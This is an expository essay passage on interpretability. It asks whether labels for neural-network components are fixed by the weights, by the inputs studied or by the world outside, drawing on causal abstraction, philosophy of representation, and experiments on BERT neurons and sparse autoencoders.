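Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ablation and patching support claims about how an intervention changes some measure, on average, over a set of prompts. These methods do not show that the component has the same role on other prompts, or that no other component could fill that role. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. One common problem was generalising a result beyond the one distribution it came from.

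Their remedy is to state the assumptions under which a result carries over to new inputs, which would make little sense if labels could never hold generally. So the argument from averages is incomplete, since an average over a sample, such as an opinion poll, can still be right or wrong about the whole population. To conclude that the label is relative to the inputs, one also has to hold that no label of reasonable length is correct for all of them. That is plausible for many parts of a language model, but each component has to be checked. The heads that Elhelo and Geva found for naming capitals may be an exception.

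### Causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a component matters, but a role label also assigns it a part in an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and shows that ablation, activation patching and circuit analysis are special cases of it.

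A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule, most simply by setting its value by hand. The network is a large causal model, N, whose variables are its activations, and the proposed algorithm is a small one, H. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an exact abstraction of N if

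τ( N run with intervention i ) = H run with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. That is, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

Giving the network an input is also an intervention, because it sets the input variables. The interventions that ω covers therefore include a set of inputs, and whether H is an abstraction of N depends on that set. The interventions inside the network usually depend on it too, because most are interchange interventions (also called activation patching). When Geiger and colleagues use these to test an algorithm, they translate values of the network's inner parts only if some input in the set produces those values.

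Their main example is a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal shapes or both contain unequal ones. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 81² (6,561) ways to patch one of the two comparisons from another input, and 81³ (531,441) ways to patch both. The network's input neurons accept any numbers, but the analysis applies only to the three pairs of numbers that stand for shapes.

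Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of that network by hand. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. But they found the algorithm by searching for a rotation of the network's activations under which interchange interventions produced the outputs the algorithm would give. This supports the second view in practice, because the method that found the algorithm needs inputs, and looking at the weights had not revealed it.

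Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so a graded version averages the similarity between network and algorithm over a probability distribution of interventions. A common score is the share of interchange interventions on which the two give the same output. An exact match depends only on which inputs are in the set, but a graded match also depends on how often each input occurs. If x2 is 1 on 99% of inputs, "copies x1" is not an exact description of the AND unit, but it is right 99.5% of the time.

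A label that rests on causal abstraction is relative to a set of inputs, a set of interventions and a class of translations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to define when any system, including a brain, carries out a computation. Their answer depends on which translations are allowed. Rotating the activations is a modest translation, but if the limits were very loose, a network would count as carrying out far too many algorithms.

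### Two inputs that are always equal

When two inputs always change together, this kind of test can accept the wrong one as the cause. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a network of five variables:

X3 := X1

X4 := X2

X5 := X3

X1 and X2 are the inputs, and X5 is the output. The output depends only on X1, because X2 leads to X4 and X4 leads nowhere. Now suppose that the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that somebody proposes a chain of three variables as the explanation:

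Y2 := Y1

Y3 := Y2

Here Y1 stands for X2, Y2 for X3 and Y3 for X5. According to this explanation, X2 causes the output, which is false.

The post's version of the definition requires the chain to match the network under every intervention on the chain's middle variable, Y2. One can leave Y2 alone or set it to 0 or 1, which in the network means setting X3 to that value. The definition does not include setting X1 or X2 separately. Two inputs and three options give six cases to check. The table shows four of them, followed by the two inputs that the puzzle excludes.

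| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Network (X2, X3, X5) | Chain (Y1, Y2, Y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | X3 set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X3 set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), excluded | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1), excluded | none | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the other two cases, the intervention sets X3 to the value it already has, so nothing changes. The chain therefore passes all six checks, but it fails once X1 and X2 differ.

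The result depends partly on the short list of interventions. Geiger and colleagues define a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, which matches each variable of the algorithm with its own part of the network and includes interventions on each part. If X2 is a separate part, one can change it alone, see that X3 does not change with it, and reject the chain. But changing X2 alone creates one of the excluded pairs. The post therefore allows X1 and X2 to be treated as a single variable with two possible values. The chain then passes again, because "the value of X1" and "the value of X2" are the same function on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the test cannot distinguish them.

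The same problem can come up with real text. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, one can't test whether a model represents them separately. Adding more data in which they change together would not help.

One reader of the post replied that explanations for narrow sets of inputs are still worth having, because models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all typical inputs but fail on contrived ones, and we want to explain the typical behaviour. The reader added that such an explanation should state its conditions, in this case "x1 = x2". The post's author answered that the condition makes the chain's predictions correct but does not make the chain a good explanation, even on the two permitted inputs. The aim is to understand how the network computes its output, and the chain describes that computation incorrectly.

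Another reader generalised the example, arguing that, given any explanation that holds on a finite set of inputs, one can always construct a second network that agrees with the original on the whole set but behaves differently on one new input. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, because ruling out such cases requires additional assumptions. The author had instead intended the puzzle to show that an explanation can misdescribe the mechanism even on the inputs for which it passed the test.

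The author seems to be right in this example. The rule for X3 uses X1 and not X2, so anyone who can read the rules can reject the chain without running any inputs. But three rules are easy to read, and in a large network researchers are still trying to find out what the rules are.

The reader's suggestion also narrows the disagreement between the first two views. The AND unit's weights are enough to make "copies x1 whenever x2 is 1" true of it in every network. Both sides can accept a label that includes its conditions, but they still disagree about labels without conditions, such as "Name Mover".

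### Meaning as use

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a different reason for tying labels to inputs. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, Smith argues that a feature's meaning is how the network uses it, and that there is no particular reason to expect this use to be the same everywhere.

Smith's example comes from small Pythia models processing sentences with relative clauses. In "the keys that the man lost are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "man", so the model has to track whether the first noun is singular or plural. Smith found several sparse autoencoder features that seemed to do this. But many of them seemed to have a more specific role in the passages from the whole dataset that activated them most strongly. Somebody who labelled the features from those passages would have missed what they do in relative clauses. Smith thinks their more specific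 role elsewhere doesn't make "noun number" any less correct as their meaning in this circuit.

A loop counter in a program shows why it matters how a component is used. The counter has a clear job, but it may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so a list of inputs that give it a high value would explain very little. To understand it, one has to know which steps read it. If a network has components like this, the passages that activate them most are a poor basis for labeling them.

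Smith describes the Pythia result as an informal observation and gives no measurements. Another possible explanation is that the original labels were too narrow. For example, a researcher might label a neuron "golden retriever" and later discover that it has always responded to floppy ears, which several breeds of dog have. The Pythia features might also have a single description that covers both the relative clauses and the top passages. Finding one would count against Smith's reading, but failing to find one would not prove it, since the right description may be hard to put into words. Researchers have similar disputes over whether some attention heads have several functions.

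A defender of the first view could also accept that meaning is use, since the weights of the later components determine every use the network could make of a feature. But the input text determines which of these uses occur, and on Smith's account a label describes the feature's use in a particular circuit.

### Global and on-distribution accounts

In an online discussion of attention heads, a researcher at Anthropic compared two ways of describing how proteins compete to bind to something. A global account lists how strongly each protein binds (its binding affinity) and gives the rule that a protein with a much higher affinity outcompetes the others. An on-distribution account lists which proteins block which others in practice.

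Knowing the affinities lets one predict the outcome of a mixture that has never occurred, but one has to measure every protein, including those that never meet. The list of blockers is shorter and contains only what matters in practice, but it may fail for an unusual mixture.

We can work out the list from the affinities and the proteins present, but we can't work backwards from the list to the affinities. Similarly, "copies x1" follows from "AND" and the fact that x2 is always 1, but it doesn't imply "AND". A global account is therefore more useful where one is available, but it is difficult to get one for a component of a language model.

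A global account also doesn't separate a head's function from its bugs, which people often want a label to do. In very small transformers, a single head can learn skip-trigrams, rules that use one earlier word and the current word to predict the next. Suppose that a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and that attending to "keep" makes it promote both "mind" and "bay". It will then help the model write "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it will also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". All four rules are equally present in the weights. We can call the first two the head's function and the last two bugs only by referring to the text that people actually write, so a label like "completes common phrases" depends on a distribution of inputs.

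The Anthropic researcher nevertheless preferred global accounts, because the main worry in AI safety is what models will do on inputs unlike those that researchers have studied. The researcher had once looked into how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions, and had quickly found some promising patterns. The explanation failed on the full range of training text, because the components were also doing other things, often mainly other things. The labels may have been correct for arithmetic, but they were misleading as descriptions of what the components do in general. By the researcher's own account this was a casual investigation, so it is weak evidence of how often careful work fails in this way.

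Anyone who gives an on-distribution label has to choose a distribution, which could be the prompts in the study, the training text or the inputs that users send. The same component can get different labels on different distributions, and the inputs that users send can change after the study ends.

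## The view that a label depends on the world outside the network

On the third view, what an activation stands for depends on facts outside the network. Researchers who know every weight in a network and agree on which inputs matter can work out every activation, but they may still not know what any of them stands for.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The lines on a map are the vehicle, and the land they depict is the content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a neuron's activation or a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as a dog's head or the colour blue.

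Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for the things in the world that those parts detect. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, gives examples from a 2020 paper on image models by Chris Olah and colleagues. One passage describes features as "connected by weights", so they must be parts of the network. Another describes neurons that detect "dog related features", which are parts of a dog.

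Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this conflates the question of what a model represents with the question of which parts of it do the representing. A content label also raises the question of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, which philosophers have debated for decades. Williams and colleagues mention the state's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and the model's other states as possible answers.

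### Identical weights in different places

The argument that weights do not settle content runs as follows:

1. Two networks can have exactly the same weights, and so produce the same activations on the same inputs.
2. People can use them in places where those inputs come from different things.
3. The networks' states then stand for different things.
4. So the weights do not determine what the states stand for.

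The AND unit labeled "house secured" has one input that is 1 when a door is shut and another that is 1 when an alarm is set. Suppose someone copies its weights into a factory machine, where x1 is 1 when a guard is down and x2 is 1 when the operator's hands are clear. The output there stands for "safe to run the press". If each pair of zeros and ones is equally common in both places, the two units have the same weights, activations and input distribution. Specifying a set of inputs, as the second view requires, therefore doesn't settle the content either, unless the specification includes what the inputs come from.

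The second premise is easy to satisfy with two binary inputs, which could stand for almost anything, but much harder with a large body of English text. One would have to find surroundings in which the same sentences, at the same frequencies, were about something else. The third premise faces a more general objection, that the unit never stood for anything beyond "x1 and x2 are both 1".

In an online discussion of weight-based interpretability, one participant applied the argument to safety. Somebody could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe, because the same weights might be safe or unsafe depending on what A and B are.

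Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms and gives a high output for white caps of a certain shape. In one country, every mushroom that looks like this is edible. In another, a poisonous species looks the same, and an app that recommends eating whatever gets a high output would kill people. Studying the weights could not reveal this difference. But the example shows only that the consequences of using the network depend on where people use it. One could say that a high output means "white cap of this shape" in both countries, and that the mistake in the second is using it as a sign that a mushroom is edible.

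### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a device in an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. When it accepts a coin, it enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which means roughly "this is a US quarter". Sometimes it also accepts a metal slug, which is a mistake only if the device is supposed to detect quarters. If we describe it as a detector of quarters and slugs, accepting the slug is correct. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the device make it a quarter detector.

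Somebody then ships the device to Panama. For some years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot distinguish them. In Panama the device's job is to accept quarter-balboas, so a US quarter counts as a slug. The same physical state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and different events count as errors.

Dennett notes that even his opponents accept this description, because they think a machine has only the meaning that people give it. They disagree with him about whether human thoughts get their meaning in some other way. A trained network is also an artifact, but while the makers of the coin device wanted it to have a state like Q, nobody decided that some neuron in a language model should be active at the word "blue". If content came only from people's intentions, a classifier's outputs could have content,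 because people chose what they stand for, but most of its internal components would have none.

Animals' nerve cells have no designer. A frog's eye contains cells that are active when something small and dark moves across the frog's field of view, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond it is usually a fly, but the cells respond just as well to a pellet that an experimenter flicks past. The cells might stand for flies, for food, or for small dark moving things. If they stand for flies, then an identical cell could stand for something else in an animal that evolved among different prey, as the argument requires. But if they stand for small dark moving things, the two cells have the same content and the third premise fails.

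One could similarly keep the coin machine's label the same in both countries by taking its state to mean "metal disc of this weight and size". But a state that stands for whatever normally triggers it can hardly ever be wrong, and people often want content labels so that they can explain errors.

### Reading 0 as true

The argument also threatens some labels that don't mention the world. The AND unit is an AND gate only if 1 stands for true, and nothing in the unit requires that reading. If 0 stands for true, the same unit computes OR:

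| x1, x2 | h | If 1 is true | If 0 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false gives false | true, true gives true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true gives false | true, false gives true |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false gives false | false, true gives true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true gives true | false, false gives false |

*Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) discusses a version of this example with voltages. The philosopher Mark Sprevak used that version to argue that computation requires at least some content. On his view, there is no fact about which gate the device is until something settles what 5 volts and 0 volts represent.

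The philosopher Oron Shagrir gives a harder example, in which a gate distinguishes low, medium and high voltages. It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium both count as 0, it is an AND gate. If medium and high both count as 1, it is an OR gate. High is 1 and low is 0 on both readings, so the difference is only in where the line between 0 and 1 falls, not in a swap of true and false. The same difficulty can come up in neural networks, because activations are rarely just 0 or 1 and a researcher has to decide how active a neuron must be to count as "on".

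Shagrir concludes that we need to know what task the gate performs. In a network, the components that read the gate's output may supply part of the answer. If they respond to medium exactly as they do to low, it makes sense to draw the line above medium. But that wouldn't determine which side of the line stands for true.

### What might fix content

Many theories of content start from what a state is for, and several of them define this by the state's history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) proposes roughly that a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and exists partly because they did. (A thing can also get its function from the device that made it.) Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes for hearts. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, so the theory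 allows for malfunction. Karen Neander similarly defines a biological trait's function as what the trait did that led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Networks have no genes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes versions in which learning can also give a state its function.

Millikan accepts that if molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a person, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, which many people find hard to believe. By the same reasoning, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of GPT-2, the model's attention heads would have no functions, even though it would write the same text. The heads in ordinary copies of GPT-2 would have functions, because those copies descend from a trained model.

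History may not determine a single content. The philosopher Fred Dretske discusses ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. The magnets' function could be described as indicating north or as indicating this sediment, since they indicated the sediment by indicating north. The frog's cells pose a similar problem, because most of the small dark things that moved past its ancestors were food. So does a network whose training data never separated two properties, like the pair of inputs that are always equal.

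One way to choose a label is to look at what uses the signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains Millikan's theory with the example of monkeys' alarm calls. On this theory, the behaviour of the monkeys that respond determines what a call means. Snapping helps a frog only when it catches food, so on this approach the frog's cell stands for food. Neander looks instead at what the cell has the function of responding to, which favours "small dark moving thing". The disagreement resembles the difference between effect labels and response labels, as in the feature that was active on business text but steered the model's writing towards war.

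On Robert Cummins's account, as Millikan describes it, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. Clouds, for example, function as producers of rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. Role labels work in much the same way. Researchers called a group of heads in GPT-2 small "S-Inhibition Heads" because of what those heads contribute to choosing the right name, and they would have used the same label even if the weights had come from a random number generator. But a part can have a function in this sense only if it can perform it, so a can opener that cannot open cans doesn't function as a can opener. The account also requires choosing a containing system, which could be one circuit, the whole model, or a hospital that uses the model.

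The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines history with present use in his theory of representation. According to Harding's summary in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task. The system must perform the task robustly, and selection or learning must have stabilised that performance.

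Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to Shea's connection between representation and success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman therefore requires that the information support robust behaviour, successful or not. This seems right for language models, which can make systematic errors that researchers want to explain.

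### Training, deployment or purpose

These theories differ on which surroundings matter for a trained network. For a historical theory, the natural candidate is training. Training changes weights in ways that reduce the loss on the training data, so the resulting components exist partly because of what they did on that data. But a language model's main loss measures only how well it predicts text, so on a strict reading, this history gives a neuron the function of helping to predict the words around "blue" rather than tracking a colour.

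Harding reports a response from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that a model needs a task that itself involves the world to represent anything beyond language, and that the tuning after initial training encourages such tasks. But tuning uses a different objective from initial training, so a component might have arisen for one reason and survived for another. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt can also stabilise a task. If it can, what a component represents might change within a conversation. That is one possible interpretation of cases where the directions for factual statements flip partway through.

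On Cummins's account, the analyst chooses the containing system and so decides how much deployment matters. Shea's account is closer to the historical theories but is not limited to training. Developers keep successful models and drop unsuccessful ones, which Harding notes is also a kind of selection. The designers' purpose matters most for inputs and outputs, because a developer can decide that output 7 means "ship" but usually hasn't decided what the neurons in between mean.

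The differences between the theories become visible when people put a network to a new use. Suppose people take the mushroom network to a country where only the poisonous species grows. A high output used to mean "edible species", but the park service there can use it to warn visitors. The table applies each theory to the output.

| What fixes content | First photo, if the network arrived by mistake | First photo, if the park service chose it for warnings | After years of successful warnings |
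|---|---|---|---|
| Selection history | Still "edible species", or nothing | "Poisonous species" | "Poisonous species" |
| Role in the containing system | Nothing until somebody uses the output | "Poisonous species" | "Poisonous species" |
| Stable performance of a task | Still "edible species" | Unclear | "Poisonous species" |

The uncertainty in the top row comes from the theory itself. Dennett, following Millikan, thinks that the coin machine's first acceptance in Panama is correct if the local franchise holder chose the device to detect quarter-balboas. If the device arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire the new meaning once somebody notices that the device is useful. But one could also argue that the first acceptance still means "US quarter" because of the device's earlier use. Other versions of the historical theory count only recent selection.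 They explain why penguins' flippers are no longer for flying, but leave unclear when the old function ended.

Dennett concludes that neither "What is it for?" nor "What does it mean?" need have a single right answer. Even the maker's intention doesn't settle the matter, because someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. Dennett thinks it is often more reliable to go by what a thing is good at. If so, it is a mistake to look for the one true content of the mushroom network's output after the move. A researcher can instead say which use the label is for, much as someone who holds the second view would say which inputs it is for.

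### Testing for content in a language model

A content label can still be useful without a settled theory behind it. Harding gives an example with BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and somebody suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if it makes sense for part of BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so incorrectly.

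Harding proposes three criteria that draw on most of the philosophical theories. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. A probe can test for information. Write Z for the property and h for the activation. The information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

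H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − (average loss of the probe)

If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the word's part of speech.

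Information alone is a weak criterion for representation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Harding tests whether a model uses information by removing it from an activation, changing the rest of the activation as little as possible, and seeing whether the model's output gets worse.

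Knowing what to remove is difficult because the later layers may not read the information in the same way as any particular probe. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make the output of every plausible and successful probe less certain. A plausible probe might be linear and no larger than necessary. Leaving the rest unchanged is also difficult because the activation that carries a noun's number may also carry the sentence's structure. For misrepresentation, Harding uses interventions that change which value of the property the later layers act on.

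These tests take the task, the inputs and the correct values of the property as given. Harding does this deliberately, to avoid the dispute about how a model's states could refer to the world. But the correct values themselves depend on the outside world. For example, "waltzes" is a noun in that sentence because of facts about English. The unit in the house would pass the tests if researchers used the correct values for "house secured", and the copy in the factory would pass if they used those for "safe to run the press". The tests can establish that a component carries and uses information about a named property, but they cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together on the chosen inputs.

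Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is a less artificial case. Researchers used probes to read the state of individual squares from its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the model to illustrate the theory that representing something means carrying information about it, and argues that on this theory nothing in particular stops language models from representing the world. However, the moves completely determine the board, so information about the board is also information about the list of moves. A probe therefore cannot show whether the model represents a board or a summary of the text.

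### Computation without content

Someone who thinks the weights fix the label can reply by giving up labels for what a component represents. The weights would then fix what the component computes, and people would add an interpretation afterwards. In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) defends a view of this kind about computation in general. He argues that a computation is what it is because of how its parts work, and that one can describe how they work without mentioning what anything stands for. *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) adds that one can define nearly any standard example of a computing system this way.

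Dewhurst applies the idea to the gates by comparing the first gate with its mirror image, which outputs 5 volts unless both inputs are 0. Without an interpretation, nobody can say which of the two is AND and which is OR. But when one input is 0 volts and the other is 5 volts, the first gate outputs 0 volts and the second outputs 5, so they are different devices. Dewhurst holds that this difference is enough to say what each gate computes, and that "AND" and "OR" are interpretations. On this view, the unit's weights fix h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) but not the label "AND".

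The reply works, but it implies that two machines that both add numbers perform different computations if one has gates with two voltage ranges and the other has gates with three. Taken to an extreme, it implies that no two physical devices compute the same thing. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and suggests that experts may have to decide which physical differences count. Exact copies of a network avoid the problem, because their weights are the same numbers. But researchers also want to say that two separately trained models both contain induction heads, so they need labels that apply despite many differences in the weights.

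According to Dewhurst, Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's gate performs several computations at once, and he lets the context determine which is most useful for an explanation. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* argues that this strategy does not adequately handle the gate.

A more modest position is that the weights determine the computation while the world determines the content. *Miscomputing Individualistically* accepts that causal contact with water can affect what a thought is about, but denies that it changes the computational structure behind the thought. On this view, most of the labels in a circuit diagram would still hold. The view would not help with the classifier of A and B, though, because anyone asking whether a classifier is safe wants to know what A and B are.

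### Traces of the training data

Another reply is that the weights contain information about the world, because training leaves traces of the data in them. The participant who raised the A-or-B argument agreed, since a model that works well has to reflect its data to some extent, but added that the model needs to keep only what helps with its task and can lose the rest. Another participant answered that the structures that matter most for safety may be general ways of solving problems. These shouldn't depend on particular examples, and one could look for them in the weights.

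The experiments in which language models read weights support both sides. GPT-6 Astra recognised Breakout, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not recognise the Japanese model.

A trace is evidence of what a state stands for, but it doesn't determine what the state stands for. Dennett imagines fitting the coin machine with a counter that reads 1,435,792 when the machine leaves for Panama. The counter records the machine's past, but it doesn't show which country's coins went in or prevent the franchise holder from putting the machine to a new use.

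The weights of a large language model are a much richer record. Williams and colleagues mention theories on which a system represents a domain when relations among its internal states match relations in that domain. Many domains match a network with only two binary inputs, but if a model relates "blue" to thousands of other words in the right ways, there may be few serious rivals to the ordinary interpretation. So the reply is fairly strong in practice for language models, even if the weights leave some alternatives open in principle.

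### Which labels the argument reaches

The coin machine can have a label of each kind:

| Kind of label | Example | Still correct in Panama? |
|---|---|---|
| Response | "Active for metal discs of this weight, size and material" | Yes |
| Effect | "Makes the machine release a drink" | Yes |
| Role | "Holds back the drink until a disc passes the test" | Yes |
| Content | "US quarter" | No |

The argument therefore applies directly only to content labels. It applies partly to role labels, because some of them contain an interpretation. "AND" is correct only if 1 stands for true, and "checks that the customer has paid" is correct only if the discs are money. The argument does not apply to response and effect labels as long as they describe only tokens or activations.

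Researchers rarely say which kind of label they mean, and the same words can be used for several kinds. "Detects dates" might mean only that a neuron is active on strings such as "4/5", which would be equally true in London and New York. But if the label is supposed to identify the day the neuron represents, that day is 4 May in London and 5 April in New York.

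## Do labels describe the model or the data used to study it?

A response label such as "active on strings like '4/5'" describes only text. Researchers arrive at such a label by running a particular collection of text through the network, so the pattern they notice may come from that collection. To check, they can change the text while keeping the weights fixed, or change the weights while keeping the text fixed.

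### One neuron on three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from several sources through BERT without changing its weights. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

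The method itself depends on the text. If v is the neuron's direction, S is the collection and x is BERT's vector for a sentence, the researcher reads

the ten x in S with the largest x · v

A different S gives a different list, even though v stays the same.

To see how common such changes were, annotators read sets of ten sentences from four collections. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or randomly drawn sentences, and the annotators didn't know whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn. Both annotators of a set found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. So the top sentences did resemble one another, but about as often for random directions as for neurons. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

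Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, and what they share depends on which sentences are at that edge of the collection. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

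Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The researchers looked for words that become steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but over nine-tenths of the trends in any one collection did not appear in all the others.

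The annotators read only ten sentences from each collection, and other questions about songs may leave neuron 221 inactive, so the experiment does not establish even that the neuron has three correct labels, one for each collection. Someone who thinks the weights determine the label can argue that labels should describe trends like the few that held in every collection. Either way, a label based on one collection should name that collection until researchers have tested it on another.

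### SAEs trained on different text

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the text also determines which directions there are to label. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as an average:

R(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ, X) ], with X from P

Here θ is the SAE's parameters, ℓ is its loss on one activation vector X, and P is the distribution of activations that the chosen text produces. A direction that matters only on rare inputs hardly affects the average loss, so when the dictionary is limited, using an entry for a more common direction reduces the loss more.

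In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other on conversations with chatbots. Each explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other's.

The dictionaries differed more than these figures suggest. The researchers defined the model's "refusal direction" as the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's most relevant feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile SAE's three most relevant features was active on line breaks, often in text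 about chemistry.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. In this case, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of weights. The study covers one small model with one SAE per dataset, but it shows that a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, since the refusal direction was in the chat model's activations whether or not the Pile SAE had a feature for it.

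Two dictionaries can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with text, so any comparison needs a baseline. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* provides one for GPT-2 small, by counting how many features in one SAE point in nearly the same direction as some feature in another:

| Difference between the two SAEs | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| TinyStories or RedPajama (simple synthetic stories or web text) | 6% |
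| TinyStories or OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Only the random seed | about 55% |

Changing the text therefore changed more of the dictionary than changing the seed (the random numbers from which training starts), but the seed alone changed almost half of it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used stricter matching on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds. The paper concludes that an SAE gives a useful way to split up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

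Features that recur across training runs seem to matter more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. Removing features that recurred in nearly every run damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many that almost never recurred. The unstable features responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided up a shared region differently. However, all 96 SAEs were trained on the same text, so stability across seeds can't show that a feature is independent of the text.

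More training data brings SAEs' features into closer agreement, but slowly. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2, the small Google model, with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference but closely matched only 2% of its features. One trained on 50 million matched 29%. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on a random part of the data will approach the one trained on all of it as the data grow, provided there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The proof assumes that both are trained on data from the same distribution, so it gives no reason to expect a dictionary trained on the Pile to agree with one trained on a set of chats.

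The activations used to train an SAE also affect how readable its features are. When Ghosh and colleagues selected varied activations instead of a random sample, automated descriptions of the features scored better in 79% of comparisons, but the SAE's reconstructions were generally worse.

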